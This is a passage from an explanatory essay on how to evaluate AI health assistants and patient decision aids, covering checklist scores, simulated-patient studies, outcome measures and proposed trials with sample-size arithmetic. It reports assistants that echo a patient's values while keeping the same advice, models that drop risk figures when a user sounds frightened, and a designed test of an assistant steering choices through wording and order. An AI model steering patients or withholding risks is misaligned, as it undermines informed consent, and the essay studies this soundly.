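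A total score can hide how poorly an aid presents probabilities. One of the five aids got the lowest mark on six criteria about outcome probabilities, including whether it gave any, yet it scored 65 out of 116, while a leaflet that gave probabilities scored 49. The lowest possible score was 29, because each criterion earns at least one point. There is also no agreed passing score, so a developer should report the criteria on probabilities separately.

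Only two of the 44 criteria concern evidence that an aid improves patients' knowledge or helps them choose what they prefer. Only one of the five aids had such evidence for knowledge, and none had it for choices. *Development and acceptability of a patient decision aid* reports that an aid for people with a compressed spinal cord in the neck met 21 of 23 quality criteria, missing the two about whether it works.

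Benchmarks for health assistants have the same gap. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to score conversations on 102 criteria, grouped under clinical safety, triage, workflow accuracy, task completion, helpfulness and conversational quality. None of these headings covers whether the patient understood the risks or made a choice that fit her values.

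Checklists can also be too easy. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, graded 110 chatbot answers about vascular disease and surgery, and 107 got the top mark for agreeing with medical guidelines. A score that nearly every answer achieves can't show which format is better. The score also didn't reflect how hard the answers were to read. Even the chatbot with the easiest answers averaged above an eleventh-grade reading level, and the recommended level is sixth grade.

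An assistant can meet some criteria through its wording alone. The models Basu tested, for example, acknowledged a patient's values but kept the same recommendation. A better check is to submit the same case twice with opposite values and see whether the advice changes.

### Conversations with simulated users

In a simulation, a language model plays the user. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues used 500 such conversations to test an AI decision aid for choosing an antidepressant (*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, 2026). They built 60 medical profiles from American health records and had the simulated patients express the same facts in different ways. One patient might mention "my morning pill", while another might report taking 20 mg of fluoxetine. The aid had to match each fact to a medical term before it could recommend a drug.

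| How the simulated patient spoke | Facts matched to the right term |
|---|---|
| Limited health literacy | 47.6% |
| Functional health literacy | 69.6% |
| Proficient health literacy | 81.9% |
| Like someone with depression | 62.0% |
| Like someone anxious about illness | 63.7% |

The aid's recommendations were also less accurate for patients with limited health literacy. It would be hard to isolate this effect in a study of real patients, because people with low health literacy tend to differ from others in both health and speech.

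However, this experiment tested whether the aid interpreted the simulated patient correctly, so it doesn't show whether a real patient would understand the aid. GPT-4.1 also generated both sides of the conversation, which may have made misunderstandings unusually rare. Shawon and colleagues have not yet compared their simulated patients with real ones.

One study tested its judges by inserting small errors, such as "prediabetes" for "diabetes". On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between two human annotators was 0.73 overall but 0.30 on the altered facts. Agreement between the annotators and a language model acting as judge fell from 0.78 to 0.24. A test of formats therefore shouldn't rely on human annotators or a model to spot a wrong death rate, because a simple program can compare every number with a fact sheet.

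Simulations can test explanations too. *DischargeSim* (2025) tested explanations on simulated patients leaving hospital, and found that models' performance varied with the patient's literacy, education and emotional state. But simulated users are easier to help than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators cooperated too readily, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did, and more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. Simulated users may also vary too little. Bean and colleagues ran each of 30 combinations of medical case and assistant ten times, and in 26 of them the simulated users chose the right level of care either every time or never.

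Simulated users are particularly unreliable for measuring persuasion. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A simulator read the start of a conversation and wrote the customer's next message, which Chen compared with the real one. Among customers who never bought anything, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest did not fix the problem. A simulation can therefore show that an assistant tries to steer patients, but not how many it would persuade.

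### What to measure in people

Even a study with real patients can miss what matters if it only asks for opinions. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an aid that reads a young patient's records and preferences and suggests up to two treatment plans. Three rheumatologists rated its output for ten cases. They found it acceptable in 97% of ratings for safety and for acknowledging preferences, 70% for the choice of treatment and 60% for factual consistency. The last figure is rough because the doctors often disagreed about the facts. No two of them recommended the same treatment in more than one of the ten cases, so there was also no agreed treatment to compare the aid's suggestions against.

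Thirty-four patients, mostly teenagers, then saw a short demonstration. Two thirds of those who answered a questionnaire expected the aid to make choosing a medicine easier, and in interviews patients said it would help them feel better informed and more confident. Patients can evidently like a tool even when doctors have doubts about its facts. But these patients hadn't used the aid to make a decision, and nobody tested what they had learned.

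Trials of decision aids use more demanding measures. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* mentions knowledge, realistic expectations and decisional conflict, among others. For the woman of 78, the main measures could look like this:

| Measure | What researchers would ask | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate risk perception | "Of 100 people like you who have the operation, how many die within a year?" | She may repeat a number without using it. |
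| Knowledge | "What do people who need daily help find hard?" | The questions may favour one format. |
| Decisional conflict | "Do you feel sure about what to choose?" | She may feel sure because she has missed something. |
| Match between values and choice | "How bad would it be to need daily help?" | Steering everyone to the popular option can look like a good match. |
| Regret | "Would you make the same choice again?" | A good outcome can hide a poor decision. |

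People can be satisfied with a badly informed choice and feel little conflict about it. If the assistant tells the woman only that she could be cooking in her own kitchen by spring, she has little reason to hesitate and may be pleased with the conversation. If it adds that 15 of 100 patients die, she may feel torn because she now understands the trade-off. Researchers should therefore count low conflict as a benefit only in people who also know the main risks.

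Researchers need a baseline for how often choices match values. With the figures used earlier, the operation suits women who rate life with daily help below about 0.78. If that is true of 60 women in 100, an assistant that talked all 100 into surgery would achieve a 60% match without helping anyone decide. Researchers should also ask about values before the assistant answers, because people may adjust their stated values to fit their choice. A match means little if the woman has the death rate wrong, so the best single measure is the share of people who both know the risks and choose in line with their values.

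Measuring regret after a year would leave out the women who had died by then, in this case 15 of 100 who had the operation and 5 of 100 who declined it.

The number of people who accept a treatment is a poor measure of success, because an assistant that steers patients toward the treatment would score better than one that informs them. *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual for explaining clot-dissolving treatment that puts the good outcomes first and the risks and costs last. The manual's evaluation measured how many patients agreed to the treatment and how many received it within an hour.

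### The missing trial

A trial that compares scenarios with probabilities could start from one fact sheet, containing the counts for each option, their ranges and a description of each outcome. It would randomly assign people to one of four answers:

- **Numbers only:** the counts for both options.
- **Scenarios only:** a description of each outcome, without saying how often it happens.
- **Scenarios with probabilities:** the same descriptions, each with its count.
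- **Numbers with ranges:** the counts, each with a lower and an upper value.

The answers should be about equally long, since people trust longer explanations more. Neutral details about hospital routine could fill out the shorter ones.

Participants would first read a fixed answer and complete the questions. They could then ask the assistant anything before completing the questions again. Many people in the scenarios-only group will ask "how likely is that?", so measuring only at the end would mix the effect of the format with the effect of their questions.

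The first round could ask older people to imagine facing the woman's choice. A second could recruit patients with a real decision that can safely wait a few weeks, such as whether to have a knee replaced. Bean and colleagues also recommend moving from imagined cases to more realistic ones. Real patients must learn the material risks before they decide, so researchers would test the scenarios-only group's understanding before giving it the figures. The group would then make its final choices with the figures in hand, so those choices would no longer show the effect of scenarios alone.

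The main measure could be whether people perceive the risks accurately two weeks later, when they can no longer repeat what they have just read. An answer would count as accurate if both estimated death rates were within 5 percentage points of the true rates and the estimate for the operation was the higher one. For patients with a real decision, a survey after a year would measure regret.

Suppose 50% of people have an accurate perception with one format and 60% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

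*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A slightly more careful formula gives 388, so 390 is a sensible target.

But four formats can be compared in six pairs, and each extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which increases the numbers needed:

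| Planned comparisons | People per group | Total | Total if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 390 | 1,560 | 1,950 |
| One format against each of the others | 520 | 2,080 | 2,600 |
| All six pairs | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |

A trial of this size is realistic, given that some online experiments on AI persuasion have been far larger.

### A test for steering

A second experiment would give the assistant a hidden preference. For each format, one version would favour the operation and another would favour declining it, and both would have to stick to the fact sheet. A program would check the numbers, and people would check that the sentences are true. The assistant could still choose the order, the adjectives and the details of each scenario.

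The steering effect is the share of people who choose the operation when the assistant favours it, minus the share who choose it when the assistant favours declining. If these shares were 55% and 45% with numbers only, the effect would be 10 points. If they were 65% and 35% with scenarios only, it would be 30 points. To detect a difference of 15 points between the effects of two formats, with no correction for multiple comparisons, each version needs about

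*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² ≈ 350

people, or 2,800 for all eight versions.

Some people who change their minds lose much more than others. If the assistant persuades a woman who values life with daily help at 0.4 to decline, her expected score falls from 0.76 to 0.59. A woman who values it at 0.75 loses only about 0.01. The researchers should therefore report how much people lose as well as how many change their minds.

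Adding a version with no hidden preference would show what the assistant favors by default. Basu found that GPT-5.2's default advice was more aggressive for a heart patient than for a cancer patient (4 versus 3 on a five-point scale), so a result from one model and one decision may not apply to others.

Real patients shouldn't receive biased medical advice for an experiment, so the medical choices would have to be imaginary. Participants should learn about the assistant's hidden preference afterwards. Before revealing it, the researchers could ask them whether the assistant had seemed to favour an option, to find out which format hides steering best.

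### Numeracy, language and distress

A format that helps on average may still harm some people. Researchers could give participants a short arithmetic test before the trial, then compare how much the format helps people with high and low numeracy. But if the two groups are equal in size, detecting a 10-point difference in benefit between them takes about four times as many people as detecting a 10-point benefit overall. Without a much larger trial, the results for such groups will be tentative.

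The trial should also run in several languages. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* (Lewis, Goge and colleagues, 2026) found that only 11 of 51 aids were available in more than one language. Translation can change what a word such as "likely" suggests, so readers in each language should say what probability they take it to mean. Dialects of one language may matter too. The trial could recruit participants as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) did, with separate groups from India, Kenya, Nigeria and two dialect communities in the United States.

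To study distress, researchers can first use a simulation to check whether the assistant leaves out figures when the same user sounds frightened, as several older models did. The trial should then measure distress before and after the answer and record who stops reading. Suppose 40 of 100 people give up on a format and 45 of the other 60 understand the risks. Counting only the people who finished would give a success rate of 75%, but the format worked for only 45% of those who started.
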